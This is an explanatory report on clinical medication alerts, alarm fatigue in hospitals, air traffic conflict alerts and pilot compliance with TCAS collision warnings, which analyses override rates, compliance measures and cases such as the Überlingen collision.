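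Finding no harm in a small sample proves little. Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, found no adverse events after 43 overrides of alerts about drug pairs that doctors should not combine, but the true rate of adverse events could still be as high as about 7%. Comparing patients treated with and without the alerts would give better evidence, but few such comparisons exist. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a review of research up to the end of 2024, found only eight eligible studies and describes the effect on patients as unproven.

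### When the doctor promises to monitor

A doctor who overrides a drug interaction alert may have a good plan for managing the risk. "Will monitor" is one of the most common reasons doctors record for an override. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital chose a version of this reason for 33% of their overrides. If the doctor then orders the right blood test, combining the two drugs may be safe.

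Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, checked whether this happened in 36 primary care practices near Boston. They took the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and randomly picked eight overrides from each, 496 in total. The organisation had already pruned its alert set to reduce false alerts. A physician and a pharmacist first screened the drug pairs, treating those with certain serious risks as inappropriate, and passed 338 overrides (68.2%).

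They then looked in the charts for the promised action, with a time limit for each test, such as two weeks for a digoxin level and three days for methotrexate. Of 121 appropriate overrides with a promise to monitor, only 43 led to the monitoring. Doctors who promised to adjust the dose did so in 21 of 35 cases. The intended action followed 214 of all 338 appropriate overrides. If a justified override requires both a defensible drug pair and the promised action, the share of overrides that were justified falls from 68.2% to 43%.

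The two results are better reported separately, though. A doctor might make a sound decision to order a blood test and then forget it, or might click "will monitor" with no plan at all because it is the quickest way past the alert. The chart looks the same in both cases, but a hospital would fix the first problem by ordering the test automatically and the second by talking to the doctor.

The 68.2% covers only the heaviest overriders, whom Slight and colleagues chose to study. The practices' other prescribers, who overrode fewer alerts, might have scored better. The figure also does not show that primary care doctors judge interactions worse than the Boston intensive care staff, who scored 82.0% on them. Pruning removes alerts that are easy to override correctly, so the same doctor would tend to score lower on a better set of alerts.

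In *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) found that some override reasons pass responsibility to another person, who often cannot see those reasons. In intensive care, doctors who chose "Inaccurate warning" were right for 40 of 48 allergy alerts but for none of the 15 interaction alerts, at least by that study's strict standard. A stated reason helps a reviewer decide what to check, but it is poor evidence that the override was justified.

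### Accepted alerts need scoring too

In the earlier prescribing example, a doctor who overrode every alert without reading it would be right 91.2% of the time, judged by outcome. A high share of appropriate overrides may therefore show only that most alerts were bad. To find out whether doctors can tell good alerts from bad ones, reviewers also have to score the alerts doctors accepted.

McCoy, Thomas and colleagues (2015) note in *Clinical Decision Support Alert Appropriateness* that most studies have looked only at overrides. McCoy and colleagues had earlier proposed a framework for judging every alert, heeded or not, by whether it was appropriate for the patient and whether the clinician responded appropriately. An appropriate alert is a success if the response is appropriate and non-adherence if it isn't. An inappropriate alert that the clinician rightly rejects is a justifiable override,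 and one that leads to an inappropriate response is an unintended adverse consequence.

McCoy applied these questions to 487 kidney alerts at Vanderbilt University Hospital. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) applied the framework to 382 alerts in a Seoul emergency department, chosen from the 20 kinds of medication alert that doctors there often overrode.

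| Result | McCoy | Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Good alert, good response | 317 | 13 |
| Good alert, bad response | 74 | 15 |
| Bad alert, good response | 88 | 340 |
| Bad alert, bad response | 8 | 8 |
| Response impossible to judge | 0 | 6 |

In Seoul, doctors responded badly to 15 of the 28 alerts that mattered. A study that scored only overrides would still have made them look excellent, because 340 of the 355 overrides, or 96%, were justified. Reviewers approved 92.4% of all responses, but a doctor who overrode every alert would have scored almost exactly the same, since 92.7% of the alerts were irrelevant. At Vanderbilt, where most alerts were good, clinicians responded badly to 19% of the good ones.

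Both sets of judgements are less reliable than those in the override studies. Kappa for the clinician's response was 0.37 at Vanderbilt and 0.28 in Seoul. McCoy explains that the specialists differed in how much risk they would tolerate, that there was no accepted standard for dosing many drugs during sudden kidney injury, and that charts often didn't record why a doctor had chosen a drug. Some of this disagreement probably reflects how hard the decisions are.

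The two studies also found that the first click is an unreliable record of what the doctor did. According to HealthExec's *JAMIA*, a news report on the Vanderbilt work, clinicians initially overrode 82% of the alerts, but changed or stopped 47% of the drugs within 24 hours. In Seoul, by contrast, many doctors withdrew an order when the alert appeared and then entered the same order again. Park and colleagues counted a repeat within 48 hours as an override, which turned many apparent acceptances into overrides.

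### Can software learn from overrides?

If so many alerts are wrong, overrides might be the best available guide to improving them. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) argue that hospitals should treat an override as information about what an expert prefers rather than as a failure to comply. They work at the company Altitude and developed the idea while running clinical software, so they have a commercial interest in it.

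In their proposal, an override does not always mean the software was wrong. They distinguish five causes: the clinician knows something about the patient that the software does not, disagrees on the same facts, lacks time or staff, must follow a local protocol, or lacks the skill to carry out the recommendation. In their example, software recommends that a heart failure patient start a particular drug. An experienced doctor checks the patient's kidney function and accepts. A recently trained nurse practitioner overrides because he has never started a patient on the drug. A third clinician, who accepts nearly every recommendation, accepts this one too. Only the doctor's response gives much evidence about whether the recommendation was good.

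They therefore give more weight to clinicians with more skill. In their model, the probability that a clinician prefers her own action to the recommended one is

P = σ(β × [value of her action − value of the recommendation])

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β rises with her skill. If her action really is better by one unit, a clinician with a β of 3 will prefer it 95% of the time, and one with a β of 0.5 only 62% of the time. An override by the first is much stronger evidence that the recommendation was wrong. Without such weighting, software might stop recommending a good treatment because most clinicians lacked the confidence to use it.

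Nobody records β or which of the five causes lay behind an override. The software has to infer clinicians' skill from how well their choices match its current estimate of the best treatment, and it bases that estimate on the same choices. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this circularity, and add that if skilled clinicians share a mistake, the weighting will amplify it. They propose checking the results against patient outcomes, using methods that separate the effect of a decision from the effect of how ill the patient was. They are still testing the framework's predictions.

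Software that treated all 355 overrides in the Seoul figures as evidence against the alerts would be right 340 times. The other 15 times, it would learn to suppress a warning that mattered, and those 15 were more than half of all the warnings that mattered. Doctors could not respond to warnings they no longer saw, so their later choices would not reveal the error. Overrides can help a hospital decide which cases to review, but someone has to judge each one to determine whether the alert or the doctor was wrong.

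### A scoring procedure

A hospital pharmacist with access to the charts could score a set of alerts as follows.

1. **Write the rules first.** For each alert type, set out what makes the alert relevant to a patient and, separately, what makes an override acceptable. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, uses separate criteria for these two judgements. Include time limits for any monitoring.
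2. **Sample both kinds of response.** Draw overridden and accepted alerts at random within each type. Follow the order for 48 hours to see whether the doctor later changed it or entered it again.
3. **Hide the outcome.** Give two reviewers only what the chart contained when the doctor responded. Have them score the alert and the response separately, with "cannot tell" as an option, and report their agreement before a third person settles the differences.
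4. **Then look at what followed.** Record whether the promised monitoring took place, whether the patient received the drug and whether harm occurred. Ask someone who does not know the scores to judge the harm, and leave the scores as they are.
5. **Scale the samples back up.** Suppose doctors overrode 900 of 1,000 alerts and accepted 100. If reviewers find that 10% of the sampled overrides were mistaken and 60% of the sampled acceptances were right, the doctors missed about 90 relevant alerts and heeded about 60. They were right in 90% of their overrides, but acted on only 40% of the alerts that mattered.

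## Alert fatigue: how to detect it and what reduces it

The doctors in Seoul responded badly to more than half of the alerts that mattered, but the figures cover a single period, and the doctors might have responded just as badly in their first week. To show alert fatigue, a hospital needs an earlier period for comparison, so that it can establish a lasting fall in appropriate responses, and some reason to attribute that fall to the number of alerts.

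Few researchers have measured alert fatigue this way. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts aimed at clinicians. Only one gave a working definition of alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. Ten reported override rates, but only three reported how many overrides were appropriate.

### Why the override rate is not enough

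A high override rate may come from careful doctors receiving poor alerts or from doctors who barely look at them, so Ray and colleagues suggest comparing types of alert. Doctors with alert fatigue would presumably override all types at about the same rate. In one study they discuss, drug interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate. This looks more like doctors misjudging one type of alert than like fatigue, so showing fewer alerts might not help.

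Drug allergy alerts at a hospital in Alabama fit the fatigue pattern better. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports that prescribers overrode 98.9% of 101,492 alerts in a year. The rate was almost the same whether the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening (98.5%) or not (98.9%). Doctors there told the researchers informally that they often expect the alert and enter a meaningless reason for overriding it, such as the default. Still, only 9.7% of the alerts concerned the exact drug recorded as the allergen, so an attentive doctor might also have overridden nearly all of them.

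Ray and colleagues propose a better way to detect alert fatigue, which is to look for a statistically significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other influences. They have not yet tested it. Hospitals should also track responses to relevant alerts separately, because the overall rate can rise while doctors override more of those alerts. Suppose 50 of 1,000 alerts are relevant. At first, doctors heed all 50 and needlessly heed 200 of the rest, so 80% of their responses are appropriate. A year later they override all 1,000, and 95% of their responses are appropriate even though they have overridden every relevant alert.

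### Habituation, discounting and overload

People may stop responding to alerts because of habituation, discounting or overload, and each should leave a different trace in the records. With habituation, people pay less attention to a signal because it is repeated, even if it is as reliable as ever. With discounting, they learn that an alert is usually wrong and give it less weight, which may be rational. With overload, they would respond if they had time, but too much arrives at once.

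| Mechanism | When responses to relevant alerts get worse | What should restore them |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | With repeated exposure, at constant accuracy and workload | A break, or a new look or sound |
| Discounting | When the share of true alerts falls | A more accurate alert, once people notice |
| Overload | At busy moments, for reliable and unreliable alerts alike | A quieter hour or fewer tasks |

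One person can show more than one of these. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study with junior doctors, one doctor described clicking through alerts automatically, which sounds like habituation. The same doctor had read a recurring alert the first time and decided it wasn't relevant, which is discounting. The danger is that a doctor keeps dismissing the alert out of habit after the alert or the patient has changed.

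*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) is the most direct attempt to separate these mechanisms. The researchers analysed about 1.3 million reminders, for things such as vaccines and screening tests, received by 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one of them. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

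A 30% fall in the acceptance rate with one more reminder is close to what one would expect if clinicians had time for a fixed amount of prompting per visit. A clinician who accepts 20% of three reminders accepts an average of 0.6 per visit. With four reminders, the estimate implies a rate of 14%, or 0.56 per visit, so the fourth reminder only displaces others. This suggests overload, but clinicians who received more reminders may also have received worse ones, and Ancker and colleagues could not judge the relevance of over a million reminders.

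Ancker and colleagues found no habituation, as clinicians' acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months. But the clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have been used to reminders in general before the new ones appeared. Ancker and colleagues also cite a study in which clinicians' responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Neither result separates relevant alerts from irrelevant ones.

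### Hospital monitors

Bedside monitors produce far more alarms than prescribing software. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. Of the 2,558,760 alarms, 381,560 were audible, which is 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. Nurse scientists examined 12,671 arrhythmia alarms and judged 88.8% of them false.

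A true alarm may also need no response. Of 168 alarms that correctly detected ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially dangerous heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment. Researchers therefore often count "actionable" alarms, those that are correct and need a response. Paine, Goel and colleagues (2016), in *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, found that the actionable share ranged from under 1% to 36% across hospital studies.

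These counts measure how many alarms nurses are exposed to, but not how the alarms affect them. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87.1% in intensive care and 99.0% on the ward were non-actionable. The researchers then timed how long nurses took to enter or look into the room after 647 potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was there. They grouped these alarms by how many non-actionable ones the same child's monitor had produced in the previous two hours.

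| Earlier non-actionable alarms | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

The typical response became ten times slower in intensive care. On the ward it hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. The bottom row includes only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward, possibly from very few children, because the researchers chose 80 alarms as the cutoff for the top 5% of patients.

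Bonafide and colleagues describe the result as consistent with alarm fatigue, and the evidence supports little more than that. "Potentially critical" described the type of alarm, not the child's condition, and most of these alarms probably needed no action. The study had too few true emergencies to show whether nurses were also slower to reach those. If 1% of ward alarms need action, going at once is worthwhile only if arriving late at a true one is at least 99 times as bad as a needless trip. That may well be the case when a child's life is at stake, but a slow response is not necessarily a mistake.

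The mechanism is also unclear. If a nurse responds more slowly to one child's monitor after 80 useless alarms, but not to the monitor in the next bed, she has probably learned to discount one bad monitor. If she is slower to respond to both, habituation or overload is more likely. The study looked only at later alarms from the same child, and it was too small to adjust for workload or how ill the children were. Later work by Bonafide's group linked responses to time on shift, the severity of the child's condition and the number of patients per nurse, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017).

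Paine and colleagues found only one other study that had compared alarm exposure with response time. In that study, nurses on an adult ward took 57.6 seconds to respond to the patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds to those with the fewest. But exposure to false alarms made no detectable difference, although it should have slowed responses if nurses had been discounting unreliable monitors.

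Discounting an alarm can be dangerous when nurses respond by silencing it, because this may also remove the next alarm, which a nurse who had only ignored the first could still answer. *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* reports interviews with intensive care nurses. One said that if the same alarm had sounded continuously for days, she would just press the button. Another recalled a patient whose blood pressure dropped while a colleague's back was turned. Somebody had silenced the pressure alarm, so nobody noticed in time, and the patient survived but recovered poorly.

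### No cry-wolf effect among air traffic controllers

In air traffic control, by contrast, researchers have looked directly at responses to true alerts. A conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft may come too close. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) used radar tracks to reconstruct what happened around 497 such alerts at five control centres. They classified each alert as true or false and checked whether and when an aircraft changed course or height.

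Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Centres with more false alerts did not have more missed or late responses to true ones, or more losses of separation (cases in which aircraft came closer than the rules allow). These results show no sign of a cry-wolf effect, but a modest one could have gone undetected in a comparison of only five centres.

The likely reason is that controllers can see the traffic for themselves. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers often acted before the alert appeared. A controller who is already watching two converging aircraft can tell at a glance whether the alert is right. A nurse in the corridor at Bonafide's hospital had to walk to the room to check, because most alarms sent her phone only the room number and the word "monitor".

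If controllers usually act on what they see, they could ignore every alert and still keep aircraft apart. So although the study shows that false alerts did not visibly harm the controllers' work, it does not show that controllers still paid attention to alerts. That attention would matter if a controller overlooked a conflict.

*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024), a study of conflict alerts in West African airspace, argues that frequent false alerts could produce a cry-wolf effect if they share a sound with other warnings. Controllers might then ignore that sound, whichever warning it signaled. This is plausible, but the study did not measure the effect.

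### Testing the explanation in the laboratory

The difference between controllers and nurses could also be due to the share of alarms that were true. More than half of the controllers' alerts were true, compared with about 1% of the ward alarms, so the controllers had much less reason to discount them. The four experiments by Manzey and colleagues help separate the two explanations because they varied both this share and whether people could check the alarms.

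Participants ran a simulated chemical plant while working on an arithmetic task, and an alarm flagged containers of faulty product. They learned how often the alarm was right in a practice block, and the researchers then gave them the exact figures. In the first experiment, participants could not inspect the containers. Of the 35 people whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of the alarms.

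This cry-wolf effect appeared within minutes in people who knew the alarm's record, so fatigue is an unlikely explanation. Ignoring unreliable alarms was also sensible, because the scoring treated misses and false responses as equally bad. Under that scoring, heeding an alarm made sense only if it was more than 50% likely to be true. People whose alarms were true 10% or 30% of the time would score best by ignoring them all, which would also leave more time for arithmetic.

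In the second experiment, 80 new participants could open an image that always showed the container's true state. Checking took about eight seconds and interrupted the arithmetic. Among the 32 people whose alarms were true 10% or 30% of the time, only two ignored more than half of them in the second block, and nobody ignored 90%. They mostly checked, and made the right decision on at least 95% of alarms. The alarms were no more accurate than before, so the opportunity to check must have made the difference.

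People even checked alarms too often. At the rate they worked, eight seconds of arithmetic earned roughly one point, while checking an alarm with a 10% chance of being true gained only 0.4 points on average. They seem to have disliked missing a real fault more than the points justified. In a real plant or hospital, where a miss is usually much worse than a false alarm, the same habit would often be right.

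Slowing the check to about 14 seconds had little effect, but adding a third task had more. When only 10% of alarms were true, participants with the third task ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 ignored over 90%. When 30% were true, checking was still the most common response. Overload can therefore bring back the cry-wolf effect even when the evidence is available. A nurse with four patients may be closer to this overloaded condition than to that of a student watching one alarm.

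The experiments support the explanation for the controllers' behaviour, but they used a perfect check, which is rare in practice, and the sessions were too short to reveal habituation over months.

### Fewer alerts

The obvious remedy is to remove alerts that people nearly always override and are right to override. Hospitals often judge the result by whether the acceptance rate rises, but it will rise even if nobody becomes more attentive. Suppose doctors heed 50 of 100 relevant alerts and none of 900 irrelevant ones, for an acceptance rate of 5%. If the hospital removes 750 irrelevant alerts, the rate rises to 20%, but doctors still miss 50 relevant alerts. The change saves them time, but it has reduced fatigue only if they now heed more than 50 of the relevant alerts.

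*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes one such redesign at a large academic hospital. Doctors there had received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital cut the number of alerts by 75%, and acceptance improved. If it removed only insignificant alerts, the clinically significant share would have risen from 8% to 32%, so acceptance was almost certain to improve somewhat.

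Reducing monitor alarms can put patients at risk. Paine and colleagues describe a randomised trial that lowered the oxygen level at which an alarm sounds from 90% to 85%. There were 61% fewer alarms, but significantly more episodes of truly low oxygen. A later analysis of the same data estimated that waiting 15 seconds before sounding the alarm would have reduced alarms by a similar amount, but would have delayed detection of sudden, severe drops.

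A short delay before an alarm sounds looks attractive where most alarms resolve on their own. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less. This count doesn't show how long a newborn can safely wait, which is a clinical question.

Hospitals may also be reluctant to remove alerts. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, an interview study, people who help govern alerts reported that quality and safety leaders worried most about an alert failing to appear when it should. Those leaders would have to explain a missing alert, but the time spent dismissing extra ones is the doctors'. Interviewees also reported that managers used alerts to work around problems that had other causes, such as incomplete medication lists.

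### Better-targeted alerts

A hospital can instead use what it knows about the patient to decide which alerts to suppress. In the Alabama data, 70% of allergy alerts concerned a drug that the patient had received before. Masud and colleagues estimate that the hospital could safely suppress between 52% and 70% of its allergy alerts on this basis.

The lower figure is much easier to defend because it covers patients who received the drug *after* someone recorded the allergy, which is some evidence that they tolerate it. The remaining 18% had received it only before, and that earlier dose may have caused the allergy. Suppressing all 70% would also remove 718 of the 1,074 alerts that prescribers accepted that year. Nobody assessed those acceptances, so a hospital should review a sample of them before switching anything off. For the Belgian alerts about switching anticoagulants, waiting to see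 whether the doctor cancels the first drug before alerting would be safer than having no alert.

Ranking alerts by severity should help when doctors misjudge which ones matter, as long as they still look at the screen. The Alabama prescribers overrode alerts about life-threatening reactions almost as often as other alerts, so a severity label alone might do little there. The hospital would probably also have to stop interrupting doctors for minor alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a July 2026 review, reports that three measures have been shown to be feasible only in single-site studies: tiered alerts, required reasons for overriding serious alerts, and software that learns which alerts to suppress.

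A hospital can also send an alert to someone better placed to judge it. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed different designs and concluded that giving prescribers and pharmacists different alerts was the most successful. The pharmacists in Leuven, who reviewed doctors' overrides, already worked somewhat like this. But rerouting alerts doesn't eliminate them, and a pharmacist who reviews thousands of useless ones may tire too.

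Training seems to help modestly. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that intensive care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before receiving a manual on managing them and 46.9% afterward. More than half of the alarms still got an ineffective response, such as silencing without looking for the cause. The laboratory results suggest that it would be more promising to send the nurse the waveform or a view of the patient along with the alarm, so the nurse can check it without walking to the patient.

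### Hard stops

A hard stop blocks a doctor's order or allows it only after a special request. It guarantees attention but also blocks justified overrides. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues tested a near-hard stop in a randomised trial, *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (2010). The alert appeared when a doctor combined warfarin, an anticoagulant, with an antibiotic that strengthens its effect.

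Doctors dropped the order for at least ten minutes after 57% of these hard-stop alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. By the usual measure this was a great success, but the trial ended early because four patients had waited too long for treatment, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. There were 194 hard-stop alerts, so about one in 49 led to a harmful delay. Doctors in the control group could have overridden the alert for such patients with a click.

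A hard stop therefore suits only orders that are almost never right, and there must be a fast way around it for the exceptions. Manzey and colleagues argue that operators should be required to respond to every alarm, however often the alarms are wrong, if they cannot check them and a miss would be far worse than a false alarm. Airline pilots are usually under such a requirement for collision warnings.

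## When a crew must obey a warning at once

Airline pilots get collision warnings from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large passenger and cargo aircraft carry worldwide. TCAS works independently of the controllers on the ground. It picks up replies from nearby aircraft's transponders, which are radios that report altitude, and estimates how soon each aircraft will come closest.

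If another aircraft may come too close, the crew first hears the traffic alert "traffic, traffic". Pilots should then look for the other aircraft and get ready, but they should not manoeuvre because of this alert alone. If the danger persists, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which is a command about vertical speed. "Climb" and "descend" call for 1,500 feet per minute, and "level off" means stop climbing or descending. The mildest advisory, "monitor vertical speed", only forbids certain changes, so a crew in level flight can obey it by staying level.

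TCAS selects and times its commands for a pilot who starts to respond within five seconds and then changes vertical speed at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate to give commands in opposite directions. They can strengthen or reverse the first command if it isn't working.

A controller cannot see this agreement. He learns of an advisory only when a pilot reports it, and his radar picture may be several seconds old. If one crew follows TCAS and the other follows the controller, both aircraft may climb or both may descend.

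### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev with 69 people aboard and a Boeing freighter with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany, controlled from a centre in Zurich. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders.

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
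|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic alert | Traffic alert |
| 43 | Controller tells the crew to descend quickly | |
| 36 | TCAS commands a climb as the crew starts to descend | TCAS commands a descent |
| 34 | | Pilot switches off the autopilot and starts down |
| 29 | Controller repeats his instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS commands a faster descent |
| 13 | | Crew reports "TCAS descent" to the controller |
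| 8 | TCAS commands a faster climb | |

When the first TCAS climb command sounded in the Tupolev, a spare copilot with no official duties on that flight pointed it out. The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. "Descend?" the copilot asked. The pilot at the controls pulled back briefly, and for a moment the descent stopped steepening. The controller, who had not heard about either aircraft's advisory, repeated his instruction to descend, and the crew acknowledged it. Eight seconds before the collision, the copilot again called out the climb command. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

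The Boeing had descended about 1,100 feet by then. The Tupolev would have been much safer ignoring both the controller and TCAS and staying level than doing the opposite of its TCAS command. If it had stayed level and the Boeing had kept descending at the 1,500 feet per minute of its first command, they would have passed roughly 600 feet apart.

It is hard to say whether the captain's override was justified given what he knew. The investigators found the rules incomplete and partly contradictory. One document from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, told pilots to avoid manoeuvring against an advisory, while another let them use their best judgement. The manufacturer's guide, available in Russian, told pilots to follow advisories but also described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control. The Tupolev's own manual ranked looking outside and following the controller above TCAS. The investigators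 also blamed the controller's late reaction and the Swiss air navigation company, which had for years let one controller work alone at night while the other rested.

ICAO has since told pilots to follow an advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction, but some crews still do not. In 2011, after a controller's error over Switzerland, an experienced Hahn Air crew received an advisory to climb but followed the controller's clearance to descend, against company procedures. They passed within 0.6 nautical miles horizontally and 50 feet vertically of another airliner, and neither crew saw the other. Investigators could not explain why the Hahn Air crew followed the controller instead of the advisory.

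### Most advisories arise in normal flight

The rule is strict even though many advisories occur when aircraft are safely separated. Olszta and Olson (2011), in *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories*, examined 36,689 advisories from five busy areas of the United States and found that about three quarters arose from normal, safe separation. Most involved aircraft 500 feet apart vertically, a standard distance between an airliner and a light aircraft flying by sight. TCAS treats anything under 600 feet as too close, so it raises an alert even when both aircraft are where they should be.

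The conflict with the rule is smaller than it looks. When two level aircraft passed 500 feet apart, crews could obey 90% of the advisories by continuing to fly as they were. Of the advisories issued at normal separation, 15% were commands to climb or descend, and these commands made up about 11% of all advisories.

Not all of the other climb and descend commands warned of real collisions either. *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2018) analysed 80,955 US encounters that began with one of these commands, and 32% happened while the aircraft were approaching parallel runways. Encounters that would have ended in a near collision without TCAS were so rare that Londner and Moss had to use simulated ones to study risk.

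When obeying does very little harm compared with ignoring a real warning, following a command that is almost certainly unnecessary can still be right. Obeying every time also takes up hardly any working time, because advisories are rare. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's Going On Up There?*, counted one for every 6,567 flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year there would get one about every eight years, and so has little chance to develop alert fatigue compared with a nurse who hears an alarm every few minutes.

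### How many crews comply?

Measured compliance depends heavily on how compliance is defined. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a report for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, used a year of radar data to score compliance in two ways, counting only first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds.

Under Method A, a crew followed an advisory if the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed after eight seconds. By this standard, crews followed 38% of advisories and flew in the opposite direction in 34%. Under Method B, a crew followed an advisory if vertical speed had changed enough in the right direction, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react and a normal acceleration after that. By this standard, crews followed 55% of advisories and flew in the opposite direction in only 1%.

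For example, a pilot climbing at 2,500 feet per minute hears "level off". She reacts after five seconds and slows the climb exactly as TCAS assumes. Three seconds after she starts slowing, she is still climbing at about 1,050 feet per minute. Method A can count this as flying in the opposite direction, while Method B counts it as following the command. Of 759 level-off commands, Method A classed 315 as flown the opposite way, and Method B classed only one that way.

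The more alarming figures spread first because EUROCONTROL published only Method A in 2020 and added Method B after receiving comments. Drozdowski and Michalski's 2020 article reported that pilots had increased their vertical speed instead of reducing it in about 40% of level-off cases, a finding that Method B contradicts. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint appeal by pilots' and controllers' federations, repeated the 34% figure. The difference matters for training because pilots who respond slowly need practice at responding faster, whereas pilots who go the wrong way may have misunderstood the command.

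The problem remains under Method B, though. Level-off commands raise its average because they often match what the pilot was about to do anyway. For climb and descend commands alone, crews followed 31%, responded too weakly to 39% and made no visible response to 23%.

Other measures give different results again. Londner and Moss counted a crew as complying if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, although the command calls for 1,500 feet per minute. *TCAS RA Survey*, on the aviation safety website SKYbrary, describes a EUROCONTROL study, which estimated from 3,800 pilots' responses that crews do not follow about 11% of advisories.

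| Source | What counts as following | All advisories assessed | Climb and descend commands only |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUROCONTROL, Method A | Required vertical speed by 8 seconds | 38% | 24% |
| EUROCONTROL, Method B | Enough change towards it by 8 seconds | 55% | 31% |
| Londner and Moss | 400 feet per minute the right way within 15 seconds | – | 56% |
| Pilot survey | The pilot's own account | about 89% | – |

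The rows cover different countries and years, so definitions do not explain all the differences. But the two EUROCONTROL rows come from the same flights, so country and year cannot explain the difference between them. An airline that wants to know whether its crews obey should first decide whether obeying means starting in time, going the right way or reaching the commanded speed.

Flying in the direction the advisory commands probably matters most. Michalski and Drozdowski separately examined close encounters in which an aircraft received only one advisory. Four crews who followed a descend command by Method A's standard cleared the other aircraft vertically by an average of 407 feet, while two who flew the opposite way cleared it by 60 feet. Six flights prove little, but the result is what one would expect from how TCAS works.

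### When pilots are least likely to comply

Londner and Moss found that pilots complied with 77% of descend commands but only 44% of climb commands. Compliance was 29% when the command reversed the aircraft's current climb or descent, and 7% when such a reversal came on an approach to parallel runways. Nearly all the commands in that last group were for a descending crew to climb, which would mean abandoning the landing. IATA, the airlines' trade association, instructs crews to abandon the landing and climb in that situation.

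Some of the contrast comes from how compliance is defined. A crew already descending at 700 feet per minute meets the 400-foot-per-minute standard for a descend command without touching the controls. In one such group, on parallel approaches, compliance was 99.98%. The 56% average therefore includes many crews who didn't have to change what they were doing, so the 29% is a better guide to what pilots do when a command contradicts their plan.

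Safety analysts often assume that pilots are equally likely to follow an advisory in every encounter. Suppose 10 of 100 advisories would prevent a collision, and pilots follow 3 of those 10 and 63 of the other 90. An analyst who applied the average rate of 66% to every advisory would expect 3.4 collisions, but there would be 7.

Londner and Moss simulated nearly four million encounters to compare a uniform pilot response rate of 66% with rates that varied by encounter but had the same average. With the varying rates, the estimated risk of a near collision was 21% higher when both aircraft had TCAS and 11% higher when only one did. Assuming uniform compliance understates the risk because pilots were predicted to respond least often in many of the encounters where responding would help most.

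Londner and Moss acknowledge a weakness in this result. They predicted how pilots would respond to a dangerous encounter from real encounters with similar speeds, distances and commands. In some of those, the aircraft flew on parallel paths and the pilots probably had each other in sight, while the simulated aircraft typically flew head-on. Pilots might respond more readily to a real head-on threat than the model predicts, so 21% may be too high.

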